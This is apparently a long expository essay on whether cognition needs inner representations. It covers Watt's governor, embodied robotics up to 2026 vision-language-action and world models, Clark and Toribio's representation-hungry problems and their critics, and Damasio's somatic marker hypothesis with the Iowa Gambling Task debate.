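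Van Gelder gives four arguments against saying that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed. The first is that we should describe a state as a representation only if the description helps to explain something, and the usual explanation of the governor needs only spinning, gravity and a linkage. The second is that the angle's correlation with speed is not enough to make it a representation, because many things correlate without representing each other. *What else could it be?* (2010), a summary of van Gelder's paper, gives the example of ice cream sales and accidental deaths.

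The third argument is that even the correlation is unreliable. Angle and speed match only when the system has settled. If the flywheel slows suddenly, the arms take time to fall, and this is when the engine most needs a governor. The fourth is that the arm angle and the speed control each other. Van Gelder thought this relation too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

The last two arguments would also rule out things that most people would say are representations. The needle of a speedometer lags when a car brakes, and a thermostat's thermometer affects the temperature that it measures. Bechtel (1998) argues in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that dynamicists are wrong to think that their models lack states that stand for external things, and he counts the arm angle as one such state. The linkage works because the angle depends on the speed, which supports his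 view.

So the argument depends mainly on whether talk of representation explains anything, and Baltieri and colleagues support van Gelder on this point. They described the governor mathematically as if it were an agent that expected a certain arm angle and adjusted the valve to reduce its errors, which is how the predictive theory that Clark later adopted describes a brain. But the mathematics would work equally well with the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, and they conclude that the model belongs to the observer. If almost any system fits such a description, we learn little about what is inside the governor from the fact that it fits too.

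### What designers learned

Allen and the cricket robot showed that designers can often replace an inner model with another look at the world, and that the shape and materials of a body can do part of a controller's job. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor and no computer, because their legs swing like pendulums. Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues (2005) added small motors so that such machines could walk on level ground. For its weight and the distance covered, one of them used about a sixteenth of the energy that the team estimated for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which controlled its joints precisely throughout each step but could also climb stairs.

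Brooks also urged researchers to build complete creatures, however simple, and put them in real surroundings, instead of perfecting a vision program or a planner in isolation. The cricket robot shows why this matters. Webb and her colleague Reid Harrison gave it a second reflex, which many animals use to keep a straight course. If the whole visual scene appears to rotate to the right, the animal has probably drifted left, so it turns right. The two reflexes worked well separately but failed together, because every time the robot turned left towards a song, the scene moved right and the second reflex turned it back. To solve the problem, the robot had to predict how its own turn would move the scene and cancel that part of the signal.

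### The case for no representations at all

Some researchers drew a much stronger conclusion from these examples. Brooks wrote that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for most of an intelligent system. Wheeler argued that we should understand cognition as the evolution of a dynamical system through its state space rather than as computation. The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith rejected explanations in terms of beliefs, rules and concepts in the head. In *Being There*, Clark called this position radical embodied cognition and did not adopt it.

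Its supporters needed a reason to think that human thought resembles the control of a steam engine. Van Gelder pointed to models of decision-making by the psychologist James Townsend and others. *What else could it be?* uses hunger to explain one of them. A hungry person approaches food, eats, loses interest and becomes hungry again. The model contains only a desire that rises and falls, with no list of options and their values, though we can describe each approach to food as a decision to eat. This is a reasonable account of eating, but it is less clear how to extend it to a decision about whether to emigrate. Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio had already objected in 1994 that the favourite examples all involve things present to the senses.

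Even insects, the simplest cases, do not support the radicals' ban on inner states that stand for things. Fruit flies have cells that respond when the whole scene moves, and Webb reports that in 2015 researchers found a signal reaching these cells whenever a fly tried to turn. The signal had the right direction and size to cancel the motion that the turn would cause. Dragonflies chasing prey at a constant speed move their heads with effectively no delay, which is too fast for a reaction to what they see. Both insects anticipate events slightly, but Webb does not conclude that insects build detailed models of their surroundings, and she thinks that accurate reconstruction rarely helps an animal to act.

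### Robots in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Webb observed that most robot engineers still regarded an accurate world model as the first step. Many of the most capable recent robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained on text and images, like a language model, and then on recordings of robots at work. It converts an instruction and the current camera images into motor commands.

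The company Physical Intelligence described one such model, π0.5, in April 2025. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", it first produces a few words naming the next step, such as picking up a plate. It then produces fifty small movements that cover about one second, and looks again. The company tested it in homes that were not in its training data. When the data covered about a hundred other places, it did about as well as a version trained in the test homes. Mobile robots doing housework supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots and the web. A successor, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts. In November 2025 the company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

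Other engineers have gone back to world models, but they now train a network to learn the model from video instead of writing it by hand. Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, to predict the results of an arm's movements. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the system compares the predicted results of many possible movements, makes the most promising one and repeats the process. In laboratories that were new to it, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, an earlier vision-language-action model, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. But like Shakey, V-JEPA 2 was slow, taking about 16 seconds to choose each movement.

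That delay has since shrunk. In February 2026, researchers at Nvidia described DreamZero, a model that predicts the next moments of video and the robot's movements together, about seven times a second. In tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings.

Joonho Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. The robot then walked over mud, snow and rubble without a camera, relying only on sensors in its joints and body. It carried no map, much as Brooks would have wanted, but it had learned in a simulator that was a detailed model of the physical world. The company Figure combined several of these methods in Helix 02, a system for humanoid robots that it announced in January 2026. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets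 for the joints 200 times a second, and a third adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. These layers run at the same time, as Allen's did, but they depend on a large network at the top that learned about kitchens before it was connected to a robot.

Brooks was right that robots would do better if they kept looking at their surroundings, without a hand-written description of the room or a long pause for planning. But he expected intelligence to develop from robots with the abilities of insects, and the robots that can tidy a stranger's kitchen got much of their knowledge from text and pictures made by people. DreamZero's results also count against him, since they suggest that predicting the world helps a robot most when its surroundings are unfamiliar.

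Brooks still stresses the importance of the body. In his September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he argued that robots cannot learn to use their hands well from video alone, because so much human skill depends on touch. Two weeks later, the company Figure introduced a robot whose fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams.

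## Problems that need internal stand-ins

A kitchen robot can look at a cup again whenever it needs to, but a woman at work who wonders how many windows her flat has can't look at them. She can probably find the answer by going through the rooms in her head and counting. In "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), Clark and Toribio called problems like hers representation-hungry, meaning that it is hard to see how anyone could solve them without inner states that stand for things. They coined the term to defend internal representation against Brooks, van Gelder and other critics.

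### What counts as a stand-in

Clark and Toribio took their definition from Haugeland, who proposed in 1991 that a system represents things if it meets three conditions:

1. It has to coordinate its behaviour with things that are not always present to it.
2. When such a thing is missing, something else stands in for it and guides the behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, in which other states can stand in for other things in a systematic way.

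A plant whose leaves follow the sun does not represent the sun, in Haugeland's view, because the sun itself guides the leaves. Young sunflowers are a harder case. They follow the sun westwards during the day and turn back at night to face east before dawn. Hagop Atamian and colleagues reported in 2016 that sunflowers kept up this movement for several days after being moved indoors under a fixed lamp, so an inner clock apparently guides it in part. The sunflower may therefore meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third, since its clock can't stand in for anything else. An inner map easily meets the third, because changing the map makes it stand for a different arrangement of places.

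Clark calls an inner state a strong representation if it lets a system adjust its behaviour to something it is not currently in physical contact with. "Stand-in" is a plainer name for the same thing. Watt's governor has no stand-ins in this sense, because its arms never lose contact with the engine.

### Absent things and unruly things

A problem can be representation-hungry in two ways. The first is that it requires reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or counterfactual. Examples include counting the windows of a distant flat and working out whether an earlier train would have got you to the meeting on time. Clark and Toribio also give an example from macaques. Macaques that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights. Other macaques avoid fighting an animal they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped.

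Alternatively, the problem may require a response to features whose physical signs are "complex and unruly". Suppose someone must carry the valuable things out of a burning house. A stamp, a gold ring and a signed first edition have no colour, shape or weight in common, and a worthless copy of the book may look almost the same as the valuable one. Ownership is even harder to detect, because the pope's ring, robes and staff give off no signal that marks them as his. Clark argued that a system can reason about such a feature only if it first maps all the different inputs to a common inner state and then uses that state to guide what it does next. Value and ownership are extreme cases of the type-2 regularities that he later described with Thornton, which a learner cannot find until it recodes the data.

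Clark and Toribio accepted most of what Brooks, Beer and van Gelder had shown about their own examples, but objected to three steps in their wider argument against representation. First, the critics generalised from tasks in which the world supplies a usable signal at every moment, as the male cricket's song does for the female, to tasks in which it supplies no such signal. Second, they refuted one kind of representation, such as a sentence-like symbol or a detailed map of the room, and then rejected representation in general, although connectionists had already described inner states that were neither sentences nor maps. Third, they treated representation as a yes-or-no question, whereas Clark and Toribio concluded that it comes in degrees and in several types.

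A fly's foot sensor, which only signals loss of contact, belongs near the bottom of such a scale. The hidden units of a network that groups very different inputs together are some way up. A state that keeps guiding behaviour after its cause has gone is higher, and states that someone can combine to think of a building that does not exist are near the top. A scale like this makes it harder for the critics to claim that a single robot settles the debate, and for their opponents to find representations everywhere and treat them all as alike.

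### The argument from deliberation

In the 2003 chapter, Clark used the idea of a stand-in to explain the most demanding kind of reason-governed behaviour, in which someone thinks before acting. His argument depends on a few premises:

1. Someone who deliberates chooses between options partly by weighing what each would lead to.
2. Those consequences lie in the future, and the consequences of a rejected option never happen at all, so they cannot act on the person now.
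3. Whatever guides a choice has to act on the person at or before the time of choosing.
4. So something else must guide the choice in place of the consequences, by standing for them.
5. Nothing in the person's surroundings does this job.
6. So something inside the person does it.

A man turns down a job in Oslo because he would hate the dark winters. He will never spend a winter there, so no such winter can have affected him. Yet the prospect of one explains his decision. Van Gelder's equations describe how two things continuously affect each other, and here one of the two, the winter in Oslo, does not exist.

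The conclusion leaves open whether the man's stand-in is a sentence, a picture or a pattern of activity, and it does not apply to how he keeps his balance on an icy pavement. Most critics dispute either the step from "something else guides the choice" to "it does so by standing for the consequences", or the assumption that nothing outside the person does this.

### A circuit that predicts its own feedback

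In "Towards a Cognitive Robotics" (1999), Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush described what they took to be the simplest real stand-in, which they called an emulator. It is a circuit that receives a copy of each command the brain sends to the muscles and predicts the feedback the movement will produce.

An emulator mainly helps the brain deal with delay. Feedback from the muscles and eyes may take a tenth of a second to affect a movement, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time. The emulator predicts the feedback at once, so the brain can correct the movement before the real feedback arrives.

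Grush worked out the theory in *The Emulation Theory of Representation* (2004), using a device from engineering called the Kalman filter, which combines predictions with measurements. In simplified form, the brain estimates the position of the hand as follows:

estimate = prediction + K × (feedback − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the feedback counts. Suppose the emulator predicts a movement of 20 centimetres and the senses measure 24. If K is 0.5, the estimate is 22 centimetres. A lower K makes sense in poor light, because the eyes are less reliable. If K is 0, the feedback has no effect and the estimate stays at 20 centimetres.

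This last case matters most for Clark's argument. If the brain sets K to 0 and also stops its commands from reaching the muscles, the emulator keeps predicting the results of a movement that the body is not making. Engineers call this running the circuit offline. Grush argues that this happens when people imagine moving, and that a similar circuit, which predicts what the eyes will see next, produces visual imagery.

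In 1986 Bartlett Mel built a program that worked in this way. It moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes and learned to predict its next view from its present view and its next movement. It could then shut out its visual input, hold back its movements and still generate the views it would have had while moving around an object.

There is some evidence that people do something similar. Jean Decety and colleagues found in 1989 that volunteers took about as long to imagine walking to a target as to walk there, which suggests that imagining a walk is related to controlling one.

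An emulator that runs offline meets all of Haugeland's conditions. The feedback it predicts does not exist yet, the prediction guides behaviour in its place, and different commands systematically produce different predictions. The governor cannot make such predictions. Once disconnected from the engine, its arms hang down and cannot show what the engine would have done with the valve half closed. Bechtel, who counted the arm angle as a representation, would not require this ability. Clark and Grush did, because the idea of standing in explains little about a state that works only while its cause is present.

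The emulator shows that a mechanism can contain a stand-in without containing anything like a sentence, and that a creature might acquire such a stand-in just to move well. But predicting the next half second of a reach is very different from thinking about a winter in Oslo, and Clark and Grush did not show that people deliberate about jobs and marriages by running emulators of them.

### Does it matter that the thing is missing?

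Clark's argument assumes that dealing with something absent calls for a different kind of explanation than dealing with something present. Degenaar and Myin argue against this in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014). They describe a woman who has to walk round a sideboard to get to the other end of her hallway. One day someone removes the sideboard, and with the lights off she walks the same curve as before. If she needed no inner representation of the sideboard while it was there, it would be odd to say that she needs one now, when nothing about her has changed.

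Degenaar and Myin apply the same reasoning to imagery. On some theories, seeing a red patch consists in exploring it. A person moves her eyes and head and is sensitive to how the light changes as a result, and she needs no inner picture. Imagining the patch could then consist in going through part of the same routine when the patch is absent. People who imagine an object tend to make the eye movements they would make if looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Degenaar and Myin conclude that if perception needs no representations, imagery may not need them either.

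Degenaar and Myin are right that absence alone proves little, but the sideboard is a poor model of deliberation. The woman walks in a curve out of habit, formed by many encounters with a real sideboard, and she would do so even if someone had put a wardrobe in her path. If she were deciding whether to have the sideboard moved, she would have to consider a hallway she had never walked through, and habit can't do this for her. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that imagery can be creative and under a person's control, but they set this aside as a separate issue, even though it is the main issue for someone who has to compare two futures.

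Even if imagining is a kind of re-enactment, it may still involve stand-ins. If the man with the job offer imagines that winter days in Oslo are about as long as those at home, he may accept the job and regret it. His mistake explains his bad choice, and it is hard to describe the mistake without saying that what went on in him was about Oslo and was inaccurate. An inner process that caused his decision but stood for nothing could not be inaccurate.

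Degenaar and Myin also reject the argument from unruly features. You can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it. These very different causes have the same effect, but nobody would say that the iron's movement represents them. So an inner state does not count as a representation merely because many different inputs lead to it.

The example shows that convergence is not enough. But Clark also required the common state to serve as the basis for further processing that deals with the feature. Nothing uses the movement of the iron to deal with magnets, whereas the person in the burning house uses "valuable" to decide what to carry, what to leave and what to go back for. Degenaar and Myin accept that someone could defend representations by appealing to this wider role. They say only that this would be a different argument, though it seems closer to the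 original than they allow.

Degenaar and Myin take Clark and Toribio to hold that thinking about absent things requires representations. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, rejects this reading, although he is an anti-representationalist. Clark and Toribio wrote that the need was "prima facie", and they allowed that somebody might one day explain such thinking without representations. They objected that nobody had done so, and that successful models of insects and steam engines gave no reason to expect that anyone would. Anyone who accepts Facchin's reading can agree with Degenaar and Myin that representations are not strictly necessary and still want to see an explanation that does without them.

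### Plans that last for months

In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser grants for the sake of argument that people can think about absent or abstract things without representations. He says it would still be very difficult to explain how they make plans and carry them out over time.

Suppose a woman decides in March to spend August with her sister in Lima. In April she asks for leave, in May she renews her passport, and in June she declines an invitation to a wedding. At each step she responds to something in front of her, but other people respond differently to the same form or invitation. Her actions fit together because of a plan she has had for months, though most of the time she isn't thinking about it.

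Her plan comes with many dispositions, such as to ask for leave when she sees her manager and to say no to invitations for August. If her sister calls to say that she is moving to Madrid, these dispositions all change at once, and in ways that make sense together. That is easy to explain if they depend on a single state that stands for the trip. An opponent who says the plan is only a set of dispositions has to find another explanation of why they change together.

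Schlosser's point helps Clark because it does not depend on vivid imagery. The woman may never picture Lima. Her plan also fits Haugeland's third condition, since she can separately change its parts, such as the month, the place and the person.

### Confusing the explanation with what it explains

The philosopher Farid Zahnoun objects to the form of the argument. When a woman counts the windows of her distant flat, she is certainly thinking about the flat, and that is what we want to explain. In Zahnoun's view, Clark and Toribio attribute this feature of her thinking to the mechanism that is supposed to explain it, as if only something that was itself about the flat could produce a thought about the flat. He compares this with the old, unscientific principle that like causes like, by which a single molecule of water would have to be wet because water is.

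It would indeed be too quick to infer from "she is thinking about her flat" that "there must be something about her flat in her brain". But we can describe many representation-hungry cases without saying that anyone is thinking about anything. In the macaque example, monkey A sees monkey B groom a powerful female on Monday, and backs away from a fight with B on Friday. We only have to explain a change in A's behaviour that depends on an event several days earlier. Facchin makes the same point, and adds that Clark and Toribio were concerned with the hidden inner states that cognitive scientists use in their explanations, rather than with the beliefs and images that people notice in themselves.

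Clark also doesn't need the principle that like causes like. He assumes that something has to guide the choice when the consequences can't, and a state can stand for a dark winter without being dark or cold. In Mel's program, for example, the states that predict the next view are lists of numbers.

Zahnoun also complains that Clark and Toribio use the word "representation" inconsistently, and the complaint has some merit. An inner state that groups valuable things together while they are in plain sight is not a stand-in under Haugeland's conditions, because the things are present. Clark and Toribio could answer that such states and stand-ins are different points on their scale. The argument from absent things would then support stand-ins, while the argument from unruly features would support something weaker.

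### Surrogate situations

In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) wrote that he found the original argument "less compelling than I once believed", because it conflated two ways thinking can be detached from the world. Reasoning is disengaged when its object is absent, and decontextualised when the person also has nothing nearby to look at, handle and respond to. Clark and Toribio had assumed that people reason about absent things without help from their surroundings, and this is often false.

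For example, someone planning to build a barn door may sketch it and use a small stick to show where a strut might go. The builder's reasoning is disengaged from the door, which doesn't exist yet, but it still relies on the drawing. The builder can move the stick, look at the result and move it again, much as Brooks's robots kept looking at the room. Clark calls the drawing a surrogate situation, which is any real structure that someone uses in place of some part of the situation they care about.

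Clark's paper, subtitled *Some Lessons from a Mole Cricket*, takes its title from an insect that improves its singing by digging. When most crickets sing, only about 2 per cent of the energy they use becomes sound. The male of one species of mole cricket digs a horn-shaped burrow, chirps to test it and reshapes it until it resonates. He then turns 34 per cent of the energy into sound. Clark thinks sketches, models and words do something comparable for human reasoning.

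Surrogates are useful partly because they leave things out. In 1991 the psychologist Judy DeLoache hid a toy in a realistic model of a room, told children of two and three that a bigger toy was in the same place in the real room, and let them look for it. They did better when she showed them the hiding place in a picture instead, or when she put the model behind glass. The more the model was like a toy, the harder it was for the children to use it as a guide to something else. Surrogates also remove time pressure. A tennis player has to deal with a serve as it arrives, but a coach drawing the next play in the sand can take as long as she likes.

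Clark regards language as the most powerful surrogate, and some of his evidence comes from chimpanzees. Sarah Boysen and colleagues offered chimpanzees two bowls of fruit, but whichever bowl a chimpanzee pointed to went to another animal. The chimpanzees could not stop themselves from pointing to the bowl with more fruit. When the researchers replaced the fruit with numerals the chimpanzees had already learned, the chimpanzees managed to point to the smaller number, because the numerals stood for the fruit without being tempting.

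He also cites a study in which adults lost their bearings in a room and then looked for a hidden object. They could not combine the shape of the room with the colour of a wall while repeating speech aloud, but they could while clapping a rhythm. Clark suggests that words help people attend to unusual combinations of features. This evidence is weaker than it looked in 2005. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and their colleagues had found that toddlers too young to describe such combinations could use both cues if the room was larger.

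Surrogate situations cast doubt on the premise that nothing in a person's surroundings stands in for future consequences. A list of pros and cons partly stands in for them, and so does an architect's model. Clark should therefore conclude that, for people who reason with pencil and paper, the stand-ins are partly inside the head and partly outside it. But inner stand-ins remain. The woman at work has no floor plan in front of her when she counts her windows. Clark says words can help when a person only recalls them, and a recalled word is an inner state that stands for something. He also speculates that surrogates gave newer brain circuits a chance to develop, perhaps by building temporary representations that guide action, and he leaves open how best to describe those circuits.

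### Can the surroundings do the whole job?

Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld went further in 2018. Their account starts from affordances, the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer to someone with the right skills, such as sitting on a chair. Other people provide many of the affordances around us, through calendars, booking forms and colleagues who can answer a question. Kiverstein and Rietveld propose that what we call planning or imagining is a long activity made up of shorter ones, in which a skilled person responds to one affordance after another. They see no sharp line between this and riding a bicycle, and so no point at which inner representations become necessary.

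This is a good description of how a wedding planner gets through a busy month. Each confirmed booking makes the next one possible, and she needs to keep very little of the plan in her head. It is less convincing about how a couple decide whether to have a big wedding, a small one or none. The town hall and the hotel are both available to them, but the consequences of choosing either are not yet present in their surroundings. Kiverstein and Rietveld can reply that the couple's past experience makes some possibilities more attractive than others. But if what attracts the couple depends on which futures they have just discussed, something in the discussion or in the couple is standing in for those futures.

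Facchin argues that Clark and Toribio's challenge fails from the outset because it assumes, without stating it, that the surroundings generally won't supply the information a person needs to deal with something absent or unruly. To show that this assumption is false, he gives the example of Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, which is far out of sight. She has no inner map of the city, but she follows signs to the train, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops and comes up the stairs in front of the cathedral.

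Facchin adds many other examples. Bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks customers have asked for. Some wasps use a chemical to mark places they have visited, so they don't need to remember them. Robots without memory have found their way through mazes by using their position relative to the walls to keep track of an earlier turn. He concludes that thinking about absent things usually takes place in surroundings rich in information about them.

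The examples are convincing, but Clark and Toribio didn't need such a strong assumption. They were arguing against the general claim that no thinking requires representations, so they needed only some cases in which the surroundings don't supply enough. Facchin admits that dreaming is extremely hard to explain without representations and sets it aside as exceptional, but even one exception challenges a claim about all cases.

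Also, the argument from deliberation is about deciding what to do, and Benedetta has already decided to see the cathedral when her journey starts. The signs at Malpensa direct people to many places, and she follows one and ignores the rest because of where she wants to go. Facchin considers this objection and replies that he isn't trying to explain how she selects a sign. But the challenge stands until someone does explain it.

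One of Facchin's own examples suggests that rich surroundings and inner stand-ins can go together. Some jumping spiders plan roundabout routes to their prey, and Facchin mentions that they move about to get a better view before setting off. In 2016, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported a test of fifteen such species. Each spider sat on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one with prey in it. To reach either box, it had to climb down and take one of two walkways, and it could no longer see the prey once it left the tower. All fifteen species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one, so something inside the spider had to make up for the lost view as it climbed down.

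Facchin's second argument grants the hidden assumption. Many scientists who believe in representations say that even ordinary seeing is representation-hungry. A ball of radius r at a distance d casts the same image on the eye as a ball of radius 2r at a distance 2d, so the image alone doesn't reveal the ball's size. They say the same of controlling a movement, because feedback from the body arrives too late. But anti-representationalists have been modelling these tasks since the 1980s, so Facchin argues that they met the challenge long ago by their opponents' own standards.

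This is a fair point against anyone who finds the same kind of representation in seeing a ball and in planning a career. It is weaker against Clark and Toribio, who thought representation came in degrees. A robot that catches a ball without a model of it has solved one representation-hungry problem, but choosing between two jobs is a different problem.

There is also a dispute about who bears the burden of proof. Researchers who study animal behaviour traditionally prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and Facchin applies this rule to the macaques. Monkeys that groom each other also sit, feed and sleep near each other, and their gestures of dominance are easy to see. A monkey could therefore learn to associate B with the powerful female and avoid both, without any inner record of who ranks where.

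Association may well explain the original observation, but it is a weaker explanation for the results of an experiment that Thore Bergman and colleagues described in 2003. They hid loudspeakers near wild baboons and played recordings that imitated a quarrel in which a lower-ranking female threatened a higher-ranking one. The baboons looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one. Whole baboon families rank above or below each other, so a reversal of rank between families is much more serious than one within a family. To react this way to voices alone, a baboon has to be sensitive to rank, to family, and to how the two are related.

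### Looking for stand-ins in the brain

Despite these objections, Clark can defend a narrower claim. People who deliberate depend on states that vary with the futures they are considering and stand in for those futures in guiding their choice. Some of these states may be on paper, and the inner ones may be sketchy, short-lived and unlike sentences. Researchers can test the claim by looking for such states in brains and in language models, where they have found internal representations.

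Some of the best evidence from brains comes from rats. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded many of these cells at once while rats paused at a fork in a maze. During these pauses, the cells fired in the order they normally would if the rat were moving down one arm of the maze and then the other. Kenneth Kay and colleagues found in 2020 that such activity can switch between two possible paths about eight times a second as a rat approaches a fork.

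This nearly meets Haugeland's conditions. The rat is not yet in either arm, the cells are active as if it were, and the same cells can depict any route through the maze. It is harder to show that the activity guides the rat's choice. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues came closer in 2012, when they interrupted brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which similar sequences occur. The rats then made more mistakes at turns where the correct choice depended on where they had just been, but not on the simpler journey back. These bursts differ from the sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw at the fork, so a direct test of the sweeps would be more convincing.

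The rats had also been down both arms before, so a defender of Degenaar and Myin could say that the rats' brains were only re-enacting old journeys, as the woman in the dark hallway did. But she walked the same curve whatever was in front of her, while the rats' brains went through two alternatives before the rats took either.

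## Emotion and simple rules as cheap guides to choice

The man with the job offer in Oslo can imagine the dark winters, the higher salary and the distance from his mother, and still not know how much each should count. He also cannot follow every option to its end, because each one leads to more options. Clark's 2003 chapter treats emotion as part of the mechanism of reason because emotion seems to help with both difficulties. Dread of an Oslo winter gives the winter weight in his decision, and may also shorten his deliberation. Philosophers have more often described emotion as a disturbance that reason has to control. Against this view, Clark cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who kept their intelligence but lost much of their emotional response, and made terrible decisions.

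### Gage and E.V.R.

In September 1848 Phineas Gage, the 25-year-old foreman of a railway gang in Vermont, was packing explosive powder into a rock with an iron rod when the powder went off. The rod, over a metre long and weighing about six kilograms, went in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. Gage survived and was soon talking. His doctor, John Harlow, later described him as fitful, foul-mouthed and unable to keep to a plan, and reported that his friends found him "no longer Gage". Damasio opens *Descartes' Error* (1994) with this story, as an early sign that damage to the front of the brain can ruin a person's decisions without impairing their intellect.

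Doctors know far more about a patient called E.V.R., whom Paul Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant with a wife and two children when, at 35, he had a brain tumour removed along with parts of both frontal lobes. His IQ stayed in the top few per cent. But he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt, lost one job after another, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared the menus and seating plans, drove past each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him social problems on paper, he listed sensible options and foresaw their consequences as well as healthy people did.

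The evidence about Gage is much weaker. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who collected the surviving documents, found only a few hundred words about Gage's character by people who had known or examined him. Harlow published his main description in 1868, twenty years after the accident and eight years after Gage died. After the accident, Gage spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that required planning, punctuality and civility to passengers, and Macmillan thinks that he largely recovered. Researchers also disagree about which parts of his brain the rod destroyed. Hanna Damasio and colleagues concluded from his skull in 1994 that it had damaged both frontal lobes, but Peter Ratiu and colleagues, who scanned the skull ten years later, found that it had damaged only the left. Damasio's theory doesn't depend on Gage's case, since he and his colleagues tested E.V.R. and similar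 patients directly.

### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposed an explanation for these patients. A somatic marker (from the Greek *soma*, body) is a learned bodily feeling, attached to an option or outcome, that steers choice. The brain region that matters most is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Suppose that a woman once lent a friend a large sum and never got it back, and that another friend now asks her for a loan. On Damasio's account, roughly the following happens:

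1. When the first loan went bad, she felt sick. Her ventromedial cortex recorded a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. It stored neither the facts nor the feeling, only the means of bringing the feeling back.
2. The new request makes her recall relevant facts and imagine what might happen if she lends the money. At almost the same moment, the old link triggers brain structures that produce emotions, such as the amygdala.
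3. Her stomach tightens and her brain registers the change. Damasio calls this route the "body loop". Alternatively, the signal bypasses the body and goes straight to the areas that register bodily states, which then act as if her stomach had tightened. He suspected that people use this "as if" loop more often.
4. The feeling coincides with the thought of lending the money and marks that option as bad. If she notices the feeling, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her choice.
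5. She drops the idea of lending the full sum and thinks carefully about what remains, such as a smaller loan.

Damasio thought feelings narrow the options a person compares by logic, rather than replacing logic. With six options and five consequences each, the woman would have thirty consequences to weigh. If her feelings rule out four options at once, she has ten. Without markers, he argued, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error. E.V.R.'s evenings outside restaurants fit this description well.

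### Four decks of cards

Because E.V.R. and patients like him passed the standard tests, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a test that they would fail. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues devised a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, give the payoffs, and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* adds how often each deck produces a loss:

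| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reports the best-known experiment with this game. Bechara and his colleagues tested ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. They stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it.

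After about ten cards, when they had drawn some penalties, the healthy players began to sweat just before they took a card from a bad deck. They also began to prefer the good decks. They expressed a hunch about which decks were risky only around card 50. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain what was wrong with decks A and B. The other three never could, but they still chose well. The patients sweated after wins and losses, so their sweat glands worked, but they did not sweat before a risky choice. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

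Bechara and his colleagues concluded that bodily signals guide people towards good choices before they know which choices are good. That would be a striking case of people responding to reasons before they can state any, which is probably why it appealed to Clark.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" is a vague question, and people may leave out anything they are unsure of. So Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and a much more detailed set to 20 others. The second group had to rate each deck, name the one deck they would stay with if they had to, and estimate its wins and penalties. From these estimates, the researchers calculated what a student ought to expect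 from each card:

expected net = win − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

For deck B, a student with accurate estimates would get 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250, a loss of $25 per card.

Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997 when they asked the original questions. When they asked the detailed questions, nearly every student who was choosing well could also say which decks were better and give figures to justify it. The students showed this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. In a follow-up, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that at least 80 per cent of the students could identify the $50 decks as the good ones by card 50, about when the Iowa group's players reported their first hunches. Conscious knowledge might therefore have caused the skin responses. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the evidence for good choices before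 any hunch had never been statistically significant, even in the original experiment.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis concerns emotion and does not depend on whether the player is aware of the facts. Their main evidence came from studies of patients who had kept most of their intelligence but lost normal emotional reactions, and the card game only added to it. Some of the patients knew which decks were bad and still chose them. Bechara and colleagues asked why these patients did not sweat if knowledge causes the sweating.

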